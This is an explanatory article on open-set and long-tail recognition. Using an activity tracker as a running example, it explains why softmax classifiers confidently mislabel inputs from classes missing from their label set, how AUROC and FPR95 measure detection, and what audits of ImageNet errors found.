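# Open-set and long-tail recognition: detecting classes a classifier was never taught

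## What are open-set and long-tail recognition?

In machine learning, open-set recognition is the task of sorting inputs into a fixed list of classes while rejecting inputs that belong to none of them. Long-tail recognition is the task of learning a list of classes when many of them have very few training examples. Most of the research uses photographs, but both problems arise for any program that labels data, including sound, X-rays and sensor readings.

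The maker of an activity-tracking wristband records many people walking and many people driving, and trains a program to tell the two apart from speed and movement. If the wristband's owner rides a bicycle, the program can only answer "walking" or "driving", and both are wrong.

Such a program is a *classifier*, a function that takes an input and returns one label from a finite list called the *label set*. Classes on the list are *known classes*, and all others are *unknown classes*. Cycling is an unknown class here because it is not on the tracker's list, even if the tracker's owner and maker know it well.

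Most current classifiers are neural networks, and they reach a label in two steps. The network first computes a raw score for each class, called a *logit*, which can be any number. A function called *softmax* then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose the bicycle ride produces a logit of 1 for walking and 3 for driving. Since $e^1 \approx 2.7$ and $e^3 \approx 20.1$, softmax gives 12% to walking and 88% to driving, and the tracker logs a drive. The sum in the denominator includes only the classes in the label set, so "something else" gets no probability. The 88% is therefore at best the chance of driving *given that* the owner was either walking or driving, not the overall chance that the owner was driving.

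A *false positive* for a label is an input that receives the label without belonging to the class. A walk logged as a drive is a false positive, and so is the bicycle ride. The bicycle ride is also an *open-set error*, an input from an unknown class that the system accepts under a known label. To prevent such errors, a designer can add a *threshold*, a minimum score below which the system withholds the label. But with a threshold of 80% on the softmax share, the system would still log the bicycle ride as a drive.

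Without a way to reject inputs, the tracker depends on the *closed-set assumption* that every input it meets in use belongs to a known class. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) states a stronger form of the assumption, that test data come from the same distribution as the training data. This form also excludes unfamiliar examples of familiar classes, which need separate treatment.

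### Where the name comes from

Face recognition researchers used the phrase "open set" before it had a general definition. A face recognition system compares a new photograph with a gallery of enrolled people, and in an open-set test some of the photographs show people who are not in the gallery. In 2013 Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues published what they believed was the first formal definition outside such test protocols, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They used "classification" for choosing among a given set of classes and "recognition" for picking out some classes in a much larger space of things the system does not recognise. Under their definition, the goal is to find a function that keeps errors on the training data low while also limiting "open space risk", the risk of applying a known label far from any training example.

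They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}}$$

Target classes are those the system has to identify. The tracker has two training classes and two target classes. If its owner only walks and drives, there are also two testing classes, and openness is zero. Adding cycling to the test raises openness to about 11%, and a test with ten activities raises it to about 42%. Experimenters choose the test activities, so the "unknown" classes in an experiment are ones they know about and have kept out of training.

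### Unknown, unusual and rare

An input can be difficult for a classifier for three reasons, each of which calls for a different response: its class is unknown, it is an unusual example of a known class, or its class is known but rare.

The bicycle ride comes from an unknown class. No label in the set is correct, so the system should reject it.

Researchers use *covariate shift* for a change in the appearance of known classes and *semantic shift* for the arrival of new ones. A drive down a cobbled street may look nothing like the drives in the training data, but the system should still label it "driving". *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a classifier for dogs and cats. If the training photographs show dogs on grass, a dog in a raincoat against a dark background is an example of covariate shift. A fox is an example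 of semantic shift because it belongs to neither class, however much it looks like a dog.

Suppose the maker adds a rare class, "skiing", as a third label, with twelve recordings of it compared with fifty thousand of walks. A ski run now has a correct label, but the classifier has had few examples to learn from and may log the run as a drive or give every label a low score. Datasets with a few large classes and many tiny ones are called *long-tailed*, after the shape of the curve when class sizes are plotted in descending order.

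Formal definitions can fail to separate rare known classes from new ones. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) writes semantic shift as $P(Y) \neq P'(Y)$, meaning that the distribution of labels in use differs from that in training. Read literally, this would cover a winter in which the owner skis every day, although skiing is a known class. Tamang and colleagues use a different formula, a change in the relation between inputs and labels, $P(Y|X)$. The verbal definition in Yang, Zhou and colleagues is the safer guide because it excludes the skiing case by requiring that the inputs to be rejected share no label with the training data.

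Long tails and unknown classes tend to occur together, and sampling alone explains much of this. Suppose fifty activities each make up one in a thousand of the things people do while wearing a wristband, and the maker collects a thousand recordings at random. Each activity has a 37% chance of not appearing ($0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$), so the maker should expect about eighteen of the fifty to be missing and most of the rest to appear once or twice. Whether a given activity ends up rare or unknown is largely luck. Designers add to the effect when they drop a class because it has too few examples, since the classifier still receives inputs from that class. Scheirer and colleagues described training data for open-set problems as "highly unbalanced and very incomplete", and later work called open long-tailed recognition treats the two conditions as a single task.

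### Neighbouring tasks

Several research communities have studied inputs that do not fit, under different names. Yang and colleagues brought five of these tasks into one framework, *generalized out-of-distribution detection*. They distinguished the tasks by four questions: whether the aim is to detect new classes or changes in appearance, whether the normal data form one class or several, whether the system must also tell the known classes apart, and whether it judges new inputs after training or searches a collection it already has in full. The table shows how these questions apply to the tracker. It also includes classification with a reject option, which Yang and colleagues treat as a related topic.

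| Task | What it looks for | Known classes told apart? | The tracker's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory anomaly detection | Changes in appearance, with no new class | No | Flag drives recorded by a faulty sensor |
| Novelty detection, or semantic anomaly detection | Inputs from unknown classes | No | Flag the bicycle ride as new |
| Open-set recognition | Inputs from unknown classes | Yes | Label walks and drives, reject the bicycle ride |
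| Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection | Inputs from outside the training distribution, mostly from unknown classes | Usually | The same, with more freedom of method |
| Outlier detection | Odd items in an existing collection | No | Search last year's log for strange entries |
| Classification with a reject option | Inputs the classifier would probably get wrong | Yes | Decline to choose between a walk and a crawl through traffic |

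Anomaly detection suits settings such as factories, where "normal" has a clear meaning and a departure from it is a defect. Novelty detection uses many of the same methods, but its users often want to keep the new items and learn from them.

The distinction between open-set recognition and OOD detection is the least settled, and in practice a paper's choice of term is a better guide to its benchmark than to its goal. Yang and colleagues date the term "OOD detection" to 2017 and conclude that, in classification, researchers in both fields work on the same problem but test their systems differently. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset. They might train a system on six of the ten handwritten digits, then test it on the other four. OOD researchers usually take the unknowns from a second dataset, so they might test a classifier of animals and vehicles on house numbers. Open-set researchers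 also discourage training on extra data from outside the known classes, which OOD detection permits. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish the fields more sharply, reserving "open-set recognition" for new classes within the same domain.

Vision-language models have since changed what "unknown" means. These models learn from images paired with text, and the best known, CLIP, can sort photographs into any list of classes a user types in. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) revised the framework for these models in their survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*. CLIP's training data are so broad that differing from them is no longer a useful test of whether an input is unknown. The survey instead defines an input as OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user listed, so a photograph of a bicycle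 is unknown under the list "pedestrian, car", even if the model saw many bicycles in training.

The revision also found that some of the five fields had become less active. Miyai and colleagues counted papers using vision-language models at leading venues from 2021 to April 2025. They listed 26 on OOD detection and one on open-set recognition, and concluded that open-set recognition had become the "hard" branch of OOD detection. The count reflects only how papers about one family of models were labeled, and the open-set problem remains.

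Classification with a reject option predates both open-set and long-tail recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed that the best way to trade errors against refusals is to reject an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold. If an error has a loss of 1 and a refusal has a loss of $c$, the threshold is $1 - c$. At $c = 0.2$, the value used in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the classifier answers only when one class has a probability of at least 80%.

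The proof of optimality assumes that the designer knows all the classes and their probabilities in advance. Cycling breaks that assumption, and the classifier accepts the ride as driving because its 88% probability is above the threshold. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons to reject an input in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. *Ambiguity rejection* applies when the classifier cannot tell which class is right, as with a car moving at walking pace in a traffic jam. More data on traffic jams may not help, because the sensor readings for the two activities may overlap. *Novelty rejection* applies when the input is too unlike anything in the training data. It needs a measure of similarity to that data, which a rule based on the most likely known class does not provide.

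### Near and far unknowns

*Near* unknown classes closely resemble the known ones, while *far* unknowns differ from them plainly. For a classifier of dogs and cats, a fox is near and a teapot is far. There is no agreed boundary between near and far, and whether a class counts as near depends on what the system measures. A bicycle in town could be almost identical to a car in town for a tracker that records only speed, but adding a motion sensor on the leg could distinguish the bicycle by detecting the pedalling.

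The distinction matters when interpreting results. Miyai and colleagues point out that the common benchmark built on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, takes its unknown images from other datasets. These images differ greatly in meaning from the known classes, which may make them easy to spot. Newer tests split ImageNet's own classes into known and unknown, as open-set researchers did with digits.

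### Measuring detection

A detection method computes a *detection score* for each input, here with higher values meaning "more familiar", and accepts the input if its score reaches the threshold. The simplest choice is the largest softmax share. Here are ten recordings with invented scores of that kind:

| Recording | Class | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway drive | Known | 0.98 |
| Brisk walk | Known | 0.95 |
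| Suburban drive | Known | 0.91 |
| Bicycle ride | Unknown | 0.88 |
| Walk with a pram | Known | 0.86 |
| Drive in heavy traffic | Known | 0.74 |
| Train ride | Unknown | 0.70 |
| Walk with many stops | Known | 0.62 |
| Rowing | Unknown | 0.58 |
| Swimming | Unknown | 0.53 |

No threshold separates the two groups. At 0.90 the tracker rejects all four unknown recordings but also throws away half of the known ones.

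*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one. Six known and four unknown recordings make 24 pairs. The top three known recordings each outscore all four unknowns, the walk with a pram and the drive in traffic outscore three each, and the walk with many stops outscores two. The known recording therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

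*FPR95* instead uses a single threshold, set to keep 95% of known inputs, and measures the share of unknown inputs the system accepts at that threshold. Lower is better. With only six known recordings, keeping 95% means keeping all six, so the threshold has to drop to 0.62. The system then accepts the bicycle and train rides, which makes FPR95 50%. "Positive" here means "accepted as known", so a walk logged as a drive is not a false positive.

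The two figures can move quite differently. If the walk with many stops had scored 0.55, AUROC would fall only to 79%, since one more pair out of 24 is in the wrong order. FPR95 would jump to 75%, because the lower threshold also admits the rowing. (The jump is exaggerated by the tiny sample, but the sensitivity to the worst-scoring known inputs is real.)

AUROC and FPR95 don't measure whether the accepted inputs got the right label. A tracker that labeled every walk a drive would have the same AUROC and FPR95 if its scores stayed the same. Researchers therefore also report ordinary accuracy on the known classes, and Yang and colleagues describe a joint measure that counts correctly classified known inputs at a fixed rate of accepted unknowns.

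## Why can a fixed label set hide false positives?

In the table of ten recordings, the bicycle ride scored higher than half of the recordings from known classes. Those scores were fictional, but real classifiers show the same pattern, and training on more walks and drives will not fix it. Softmax measures how well one label fits compared with the others, not whether any of them fits. Training also doesn't reward features that don't help separate the known classes, so the network may have learned nothing about pedalling. Its confidence can even rise as inputs get further from the training data.

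### Softmax only compares labels with one another

Suppose a classifier with three labels produces the logits (5, 1, 0) for one input and (1, −3, −4) for another. If a logit measures evidence for a class, the first input has strong evidence for the top class and the second has little. Softmax gives the top class 97.6% in both cases. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{z_i}$ makes the reason visible:

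$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{z_j - z_i}}$$

The output depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit never changes it, a property called *shift invariance*. In both cases the top logit is 4 above the second and 5 above the third, so its share is $1/(1 + e^{-4} + e^{-5}) \approx 0.976$. The tracker's logits of 1 for walking and 3 for driving give 88% to driving, as would logits of −9 and −7.

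Training does not recover the information that softmax discards. The usual training loss, *cross-entropy*, is the negative logarithm of the softmax share of the correct label, so it depends on the logits only through softmax. A network that outputs the logits (5, 1, 0) for an example incurs the same loss as one that outputs (1, −3, −4). Some detection scores use the raw logits and so keep their overall level, but the loss does not tie that level to how familiar an input is.

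This does not make softmax a mistake. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, point out that Bayesian decision theory makes it the correct way to turn logits trained with cross-entropy into class probabilities. But, like the tracker's 88%, they hold only if the input belongs to a known class. The overall chance that a recording $x$ is a drive has two factors:

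$$P(\text{driving} \mid x) = P(\text{driving} \mid x, \text{known class}) \times P(\text{known class} \mid x)$$

Suppose a tracker trained only on walks and drives gives a recording a softmax share of 88% for driving. That share estimates the probability of a drive, assuming the recording is either a walk or a drive. If only one in ten similar recordings is either of these, the chance of a drive is 8.8%. The tracker cannot learn that one-in-ten rate from its training data, which contains only walks and drives.

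*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) bases a general criticism on this gap. Scores based on softmax or logits measure *label uncertainty*, which is doubt about which known label applies and is grounds for ambiguity rejection. Novelty rejection requires a measure of *OOD uncertainty*, which is doubt about whether the input comes from the training distribution. Either uncertainty can be high while the other is low.

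Some ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so more than one label is correct. Classifiers were much less certain about these than about other known images. When Li and colleagues tried to separate them from images of unknown classes, AUROC was only about 60%. But the classifiers were as certain about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about known images. Across 14 models and several sets of unknown images, the common logit-based scores had an average FPR95 above 60%.

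The same pattern appeared in text. A language model that was 96.3% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another had an FPR95 above 95% on SNLI and above 92% on QNLI, two outside datasets. SNLI is weak evidence about unknown classes because it uses the same three labels as the training data, so accepting its examples is arguably right. QNLI has a different task, which is to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

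*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tests a classifier that sorts recordings of brain activity into normal and abnormal. Its performance fell almost to chance on out-of-distribution recordings, without a matching drop in confidence. The largest softmax share was distributed similarly for these recordings and ordinary ones, so a threshold on that share would have done little to filter out the unreliable answers. The researchers produced the unfamiliar recordings by perturbing data, so the test concerns covariate shift rather than new classes.

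Better estimates of uncertainty may not close the gap. Bayesian methods try to isolate *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from limited training data. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks towards zero as data on the known classes accumulate, even though there are as many unknown classes as before. In a small experiment with three known classes (airplanes, dogs and trucks), detection of unknown classes got worse as they added training data. A tracker trained on ten million walks and drives would have almost no uncertainty about where to draw the line between the two, but nothing in that training would lead it to flag a bicycle ride as neither.

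### Training discards features that the labels do not need

No score can use information that the network has thrown away. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, set out mathematically which information a classifier keeps. Let $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ be the average inputs of the $k$ known classes. They define the *Semantic Difference Space* as

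$$S = \text{span}(\{\mu_1 - \mu_2, \dots, \mu_{k-1} - \mu_k\})$$

The span of the differences between class averages contains every direction that can be built by scaling and adding those differences. With $k$ classes, it has at most $k - 1$ dimensions. Every direction at right angles to the span belongs to what is called the *Covariate Space*.

Their Theorem 1 concerns a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It assumes each class's inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same unit spread in every direction. If two classes have the same average within $S$, the trained classifier's outputs for them have identical distributions, however much the classes differ in the Covariate Space.

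Here is the tracker with two features:

| Activity | Speed (km/h) | Pedal strokes a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Walking (known) | 5 | 0 |
| Driving (known) | 30 | 0 |
| Bicycle ride (unknown) | 30 | 80 |

The averages for driving and walking differ by (25, 0), so $S$ is the speed axis. The bicycle ride differs from driving by (0, 80), which has no component along that axis. Suppose training produces a gap of 0.4 × (speed − 17.5) between the driving and walking logits. For a drive at 30 km/h the gap is 5, and softmax gives driving 99.3%. The bicycle ride also gets 99.3%, because its most obvious feature has a weight of zero.

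A threshold of 80% would reject a slower bike ride at 20 km/h, where the gap is 1 and driving gets only 73%. But it would also reject every car moving at that speed, because the low score comes from the ambiguous speed rather than any evidence of cycling.

The proof follows a single weight through training. Each training step changes the weight in response to the data and also shrinks it slightly through *weight decay*, a standard penalty on large weights. If a feature has the same average in every class, the label carries no information about it, and the data's contribution to the gradient reduces to the covariance between the feature and the predicted probability of a class. Long and colleagues assume that this covariance never has the opposite sign to the weight, and that the classifier predicts each class equally often on average, as expected with balanced data. Under these assumptions,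 the data and weight decay both push the weight towards zero, and its size falls by at least a fixed proportion at every step.

In the bicycle example, weight decay keeps the tracker from responding to pedalling by accident. Every walk and drive has zero pedal strokes, so the data don't change the pedal weights. Without weight decay, those weights would stay at their random starting values. A difference of only 0.05 between the driving and walking weights would then shift the logit gap by 4 at 80 strokes a minute, making the tracker more or less certain of a drive depending on which weight is larger.

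Long and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data with four features, two of which distinguished the four known classes. They rotated the data at random so that the useful directions did not line up with single features. When an unknown class differed from a known one only in the other two directions, three detection scores had AUROCs between 49.5% and 51.6%, no better than guessing. When it also differed in the directions that distinguished the known classes, the AUROCs were 73% to 80%.

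The label set determines $S$, so a different list of labels can make the same unknown class detectable. Suppose the maker adds "exercise bike", with an average of (0, 80). The differences between the three averages now span the whole plane, so the classifier has to use pedal strokes. Detection requires a difference within $S$, but such a difference doesn't guarantee it. The bicycle ride is 30 units from the exercise bike's average and 80 from driving's. With the equal spreads that the theorem assumes, the best classifier picks the nearest average, so it would confidently log an exercise-bike session.

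The clearest test on real images changed the labels and left the images alone. DomainNet is a collection of pictures with two labels each, one for the object and one for the visual style, such as painting or photograph. Long and colleagues trained one network to recognise 300 kinds of object and another to recognise five styles, using the same pictures. They then showed both networks 50 new kinds of object in the familiar styles. On the network with object labels, fifteen detection methods had AUROCs between 63% and 76%. On the network with style labels, the same methods scored between 49% and 52%. (A similar experiment merged many dog breeds into one "dog" label, after which the methods could no longer pick out unseen breeds.)

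Li and colleagues give an example closer to the tracker. They trained a network to distinguish pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The network did not need the features that separate cats from dogs to tell cats from airplanes and trucks, and its internal features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. A method that measures how far an input's features lie from each known class detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

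When a network responds similarly to known and unknown classes, the overlap can be mistaken for a property of the classes themselves. In *Known Meets Unknown*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) add random noise to a network's weights and measure how much its predictions change. The measure separated known from unknown inputs well, except when the unknown classes resembled known ones. They attribute the failure to an inherent overlap between the classes. That explanation will sometimes be right, but cats and dogs are easy to tell apart, and anything that counts pedal strokes can easily tell drives from bicycle rides. In those cases the overlap comes from the labels the network learned from.

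#### How far the theorem carries over to real networks

Real networks are not linear, and Long and colleagues offer a second theorem for the nonlinear case. Let $c$ be a feature that has no bearing on the correct label. The theorem limits how strongly the network's output $f$ can respond to $c$ when its value lies between $a$ and $b$:

$$\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial c}\right| \leq \frac{4\epsilon}{p_m \, P \, k \, (b - a)^2}$$

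Here $\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the average loss, $p_m$ is the lowest density of training data for $c$ between $a$ and $b$, $P$ is the share of the training distribution in the region under study, and $k$ is a constant that depends on the loss function. As the loss approaches zero, so does the response to $c$.

The result assumes that features are independent and that the output changes with $c$ at a constant rate throughout the region. Neither assumption holds in general. For instance, speed and engine vibration rise together in a car, so a network could rely on either. Long and colleagues call the theorem a conceptual extension of the linear case, not a full description of how modern networks learn.

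The condition on $p_m$ is a bigger problem for the bicycle ride. The bound applies only where the training data contain a range of values for the feature, and no walk or drive has anything near 80 pedal strokes a minute. A linear classifier with a weight of zero on pedalling is unaffected by it at any speed, but a nonlinear network could be insensitive to small changes around zero strokes and still respond strongly at 80. The theorem therefore doesn't determine how a real network would respond to pedalling, so it doesn't show that the network would miss the ride.

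Real networks also appear to keep features they do not need. Networks trained on ImageNet could often distinguish its ordinary photographs from blurred or otherwise corrupted ones, and from paintings and other renditions of the same objects. The best of ten detection scores had AUROCs of 86% for the corrupted images and 88.5% for the renditions, although neither change affects the correct label. Long and colleagues suggest that training brings unintended features into the Semantic Difference Space, but the images could also be detectable because corruption damages the useful features. Their results make this plausible, because the network trained on DomainNet objects easily detected crude line drawings as an unfamiliar style but classified only 14.5% of the objects in them correctly.

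A *probe* shows more directly what information a network has kept. Researchers freeze the network and train a small linear classifier on its internal features to separate known inputs from a particular set of unknown ones. This training uses examples of the unknown classes, which a deployed system would not have, so a probe measures what the features contain rather than what a detection method can achieve. On SSB-hard, a set of unknown classes that closely resemble those in ImageNet, the probe of Long and colleagues reached an AUROC of 96.8%, compared with 77.2% for the best ordinary detection score. The features contained most of the information needed to separate known from unknown inputs, but the detection scores failed to use it.

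Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by separating detection errors caused by missing features from those caused by irrelevant ones. A distance-based score adds up differences along every feature direction, including the many unrelated to the unknown class. Keeping only the most useful directions for a given set of unknown images raised AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, but those same directions made detection worse on other sets. Even if a tracker's network retains some trace of pedalling, its maker can't find that trace without having examples of bicycle rides, or at least thinking to look for them.

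Larger models retain more of the information needed to separate known from unknown classes, but the improvement with size is slow. Even with a very large image model trained on internet data, Li and colleagues' linear probe fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC when separating ImageNet from a set of similar unknown classes. A nonlinear detector might separate inputs that a linear probe cannot, so their claim that this error is irreducible for any method using the model's features is too strong.

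A classifier trained only on known classes can sometimes identify unknown inputs, so their broader conclusion that it "cannot be expected to identify OOD points" is right only in the sense that nothing guarantees it will. In the tests by Long and colleagues, several scores exceeded 90% AUROC when the unknown inputs came from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. The features needed to separate a thousand ImageNet classes also help distinguish many other things. A tracker with two labels has far fewer such features to use.

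### Confidence can grow far from the training data

The linear tracker has a single boundary, at 17.5 km/h. It labels everything faster as "driving", and its confidence increases with distance from the boundary. A drive at 30 km/h gets 99.3%. On an airliner at 850 km/h, the gap between the logits is 333, so the tracker labels the flight "driving" with higher confidence than it has given any actual car trip.

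*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) gave an early demonstration that image classifiers can confidently assign labels to images that show none of their classes. An evolutionary algorithm started from random images, repeatedly altered them and kept the versions that a network classified with the greatest confidence. For each of the ten digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced images that looked nothing like digits but that a handwritten-digit network classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. For a network trained on ImageNet, images built from regular patterns reached a median confidence of 88% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as natural photographs. Images resembling television static were harder to evolve. Their median confidence was about 22% after 20,000 rounds, although images for 45 of the thousand classes still reached 99%.

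Nguyen and colleagues proposed that the region a classifier assigns to a class can be far larger than the region containing examples of that class, because the classifier divides the whole space of possible inputs among its labels. An image far inside the assigned region can then get high confidence without resembling anything in the training data. They also found that the method worked least well on ImageNet's many cat and dog classes. One possible reason is that, with softmax, an image must score high for one breed and low for all similar breeds to get high confidence.

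Hein and colleagues later proved that growing confidence is built into a large family of networks. *ReLU networks* consist of simple units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network cuts the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so once the line leaves a region it cannot come back. There are finitely many of them, so the line must eventually stay in one for good. From there on, each logit has the form

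$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \, (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants for that region. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls away from the others at a steady rate as $\alpha$ grows, and because softmax depends only on the gaps, its share approaches 100%. This happens for almost every starting input. The exception is a region where two classes have identical $v_k$, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. No threshold on the softmax share can catch these inputs.

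The theorem applies to inputs that can grow without limit, but real inputs can't. Pixels, for example, have a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how much they had to scale up random noise before a network gave it 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The scaled-up noise was no longer a valid image, but after the researchers forced the pixels back into the permitted range, at least 98.7% of the images for each of four networks still got more than 95% confidence.

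Confidence is less extreme on inputs that nobody has scaled or evolved. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images, 82.5% on random noise and 80% on photographs of house numbers. The digit network averaged 99% on digits and 46% on noise. So confidence usually falls on plainly unfamiliar inputs, but often not by enough to reject them. With an FPR95 of 78%, the CIFAR-10 network would have accepted most of the house numbers as animals or vehicles.

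Some classifiers lack this property. In an older design, the *radial basis function network*, each logit is a sum of contributions from individual training examples that fade with distance. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so softmax gives the classes nearly equal probabilities. Such a tracker would give walking and driving about 50% each on the airliner, and a threshold would reject the flight. Hein and colleagues also proved this, and called finding a comparable guarantee for neural networks an important open problem. Even such a guarantee wouldn't help with the bicycle ride if the network's features placed it among the drives.

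### Why a closed test set cannot count these errors

A developer normally estimates a classifier's error rate on examples held back from training. If all these examples come from known classes, the estimate leaves out open-set errors.

Suppose an activity tracker labels every recording as either "walking" or "driving". Its maker tests it on 500 walks and 500 drives, and it mislabels only ten, all of them walks. Its accuracy is 99%, and 98% of the 510 recordings labelled "driving" are drives. Customers then record another 500 walks and 500 drives, with the same error rate, plus 100 bicycle rides, which the tracker labels "driving". Now only 500 of the 610 "driving" labels are correct, or 82%. Testing on more walks and drives would make the 98% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't reveal this drop because the test would still contain no bicycle rides.

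Checking the tracker's probabilities against its results can also miss false positives from activities outside its label set. A classifier is *calibrated* if, among the inputs to which it gives 88%, about 88% turn out to have that label. Suppose 100 test recordings receive 88% for driving, and 88 of them are correct. If the tracker has no label for cycling and 20 bicycle rides also receive 88% for driving, only 88 of the 120 recordings are correct, or 73%. The calibration test was accurate for the known classes, but it included no bicycle rides.

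A low test error also does not indicate that open-set errors will be rare. Hein and colleagues trained two versions of a network on photographs of house numbers, one in the ordinary way and one with an added penalty for confident predictions on noise. Their test errors were 3.53% and 3.52%. On photographs of classrooms, the first network had an average confidence of 72% and an FPR95 of 32.4%, compared with 15% and 1.2% for the second. A developer comparing them on the closed test set would have had no reason to prefer either.

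The test labels can also hide the problem. If the maker asks annotators to sort recordings from real users into walks and drives, the annotators, like the tracker, have no label for a bicycle ride. They may leave the ride out of the test, or they may label it a drive, in which case the tracker's mistake of calling it a drive counts as a correct answer.

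## How often do missing classes cause errors in practice?

To count errors that involve missing classes, reviewers have to examine a classifier's inputs without being limited to its label set. The results depend heavily on how the inputs were collected. ImageNet's creators searched for pictures of its thousand classes. Objects outside the label set contributed to errors on about 0.3% of images in one large sample of those pictures. In a collection of skin cases from ordinary clinics, about 20% involved a condition outside the 26 most common ones.

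A missing label causes an error if no label in the set was correct, as with the bicycle ride. If a correct label was available, the missing one only contributes to the error. For example, a tracker might log a whole recording as a drive when its owner walked for five minutes and cycled for ten. "Walking" would have been partly right, but the cycling raised the score for "driving".

### Two audits of ImageNet

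Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed every apparent mistake that ViT-3B, a classifier with three billion parameters, made on about 20,000 ImageNet photographs. Many photographs show several things, so an earlier team had listed all the labels it considered correct for each one. ViT-3B gave an answer outside those lists 676 times. A panel of five reviewers decided that 378 of these answers were mistakes, and that in the other 298 cases the answer was correct or unclear, or the original label was at fault.

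Most of these errors, 64%, were confusions between similar known classes, such as two breeds of dog. In 54 cases (14.3%), the picture contained an object outside the label set that resembled the predicted class. One photograph labelled "syringe" also showed a chinchilla, which is not an ImageNet class, and the model predicted "hamster". In another 13.8%, the model appeared to rely on misleading context, as when it predicted "desktop computer" for a desk with a screen and mouse but no desktop computer. The remaining 7.9% involved unusual examples of known classes.

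In all 54 cases, the missing label contributed to the error but was not its only cause. The panel had already set aside pictures with a faulty original label, so each remaining picture contained something on ImageNet's list. In the picture with the chinchilla and the syringe, the model could have answered "syringe". If "chinchilla" had been on the list, the model might also have been right about the animal, since the test accepts any listed object in the picture. ImageNet has few pictures that contain only unlisted objects, so the 0.3% figure cannot be used to predict how often a camera app would be shown something it has no label for.

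The panel also reviewed a more accurate model, Greedy Soups, and found that 10.4% of its 249 mistakes involved unlisted objects. For ViT-3B on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test pictures, the share was 9.4%, but that is only five of the 53 mistakes sampled. The overall mix of mistakes did not differ significantly from that in the main audit. These were among the best classifiers of 2022, and newer ones may have a different mix.

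Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, replaced the panel with a program so that they could audit 962 models. The program first removes answers that the fuller lists of labels count as correct. It then removes confusions between similar known classes, using 161 groups of classes that the researchers thought an untrained person could mix up. It checks each remaining error for an unlisted object. In one example, the original label is "coral reef", but the photograph also shows two blue-cheeked butterflyfish, a species outside the label set. The model answers "rock beauty", the closest fish on the list. The check has three steps:

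1. The program uses CLIP's internal features to find the ten ImageNet training images most similar to the photograph. If any of them belongs to the same group as the model's answer, the program concludes that the photograph shows something like that answer. In this case, all ten are rock beauties. If there is no match, the program stops the check and considers other explanations.
2. It collects possible names for the object. Some are ImageNet classes from the same group as the answer. Others come from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. The program takes the answer's siblings in WordNet and the broader terms above it, stopping before any term that also covers the original label. "Butterflyfish" is one of the broader terms in this example.
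3. CLIP scores each name against the photograph. If the best match is not an ImageNet class, the program records an *out-of-vocabulary error*.

Out-of-vocabulary errors were much more common in pictures of man-made objects than of living things. Peychev and colleagues suggest that this is because ImageNet's list of classes covers the living things in its pictures more completely, and because pictures of man-made objects often contain many other things. Among the most accurate models, the number of these errors on man-made objects fell quickly as accuracy improved, but their share of the remaining errors grew because other kinds of error fell faster.

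The program is much less reliable on individual pictures than its totals suggest. It found 49 out-of-vocabulary errors for ViT-3B, close to the panel's 54, but only 20 pictures were in both groups. Of the panel's other 34, the program attributed 11 to misleading context and nine to confusion between known classes, and left 14 unexplained. Some disagreement is reasonable, since a mistake can fit more than one category. Peychev and colleagues examined the 85 mistakes, across all categories, that the program and the panel had explained differently, and thought the panel was clearly right in only 32. The trends across models are still only suggestive, because the program's own error rate could vary with the accuracy of the model it is checking.

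### Skin conditions outside the label set

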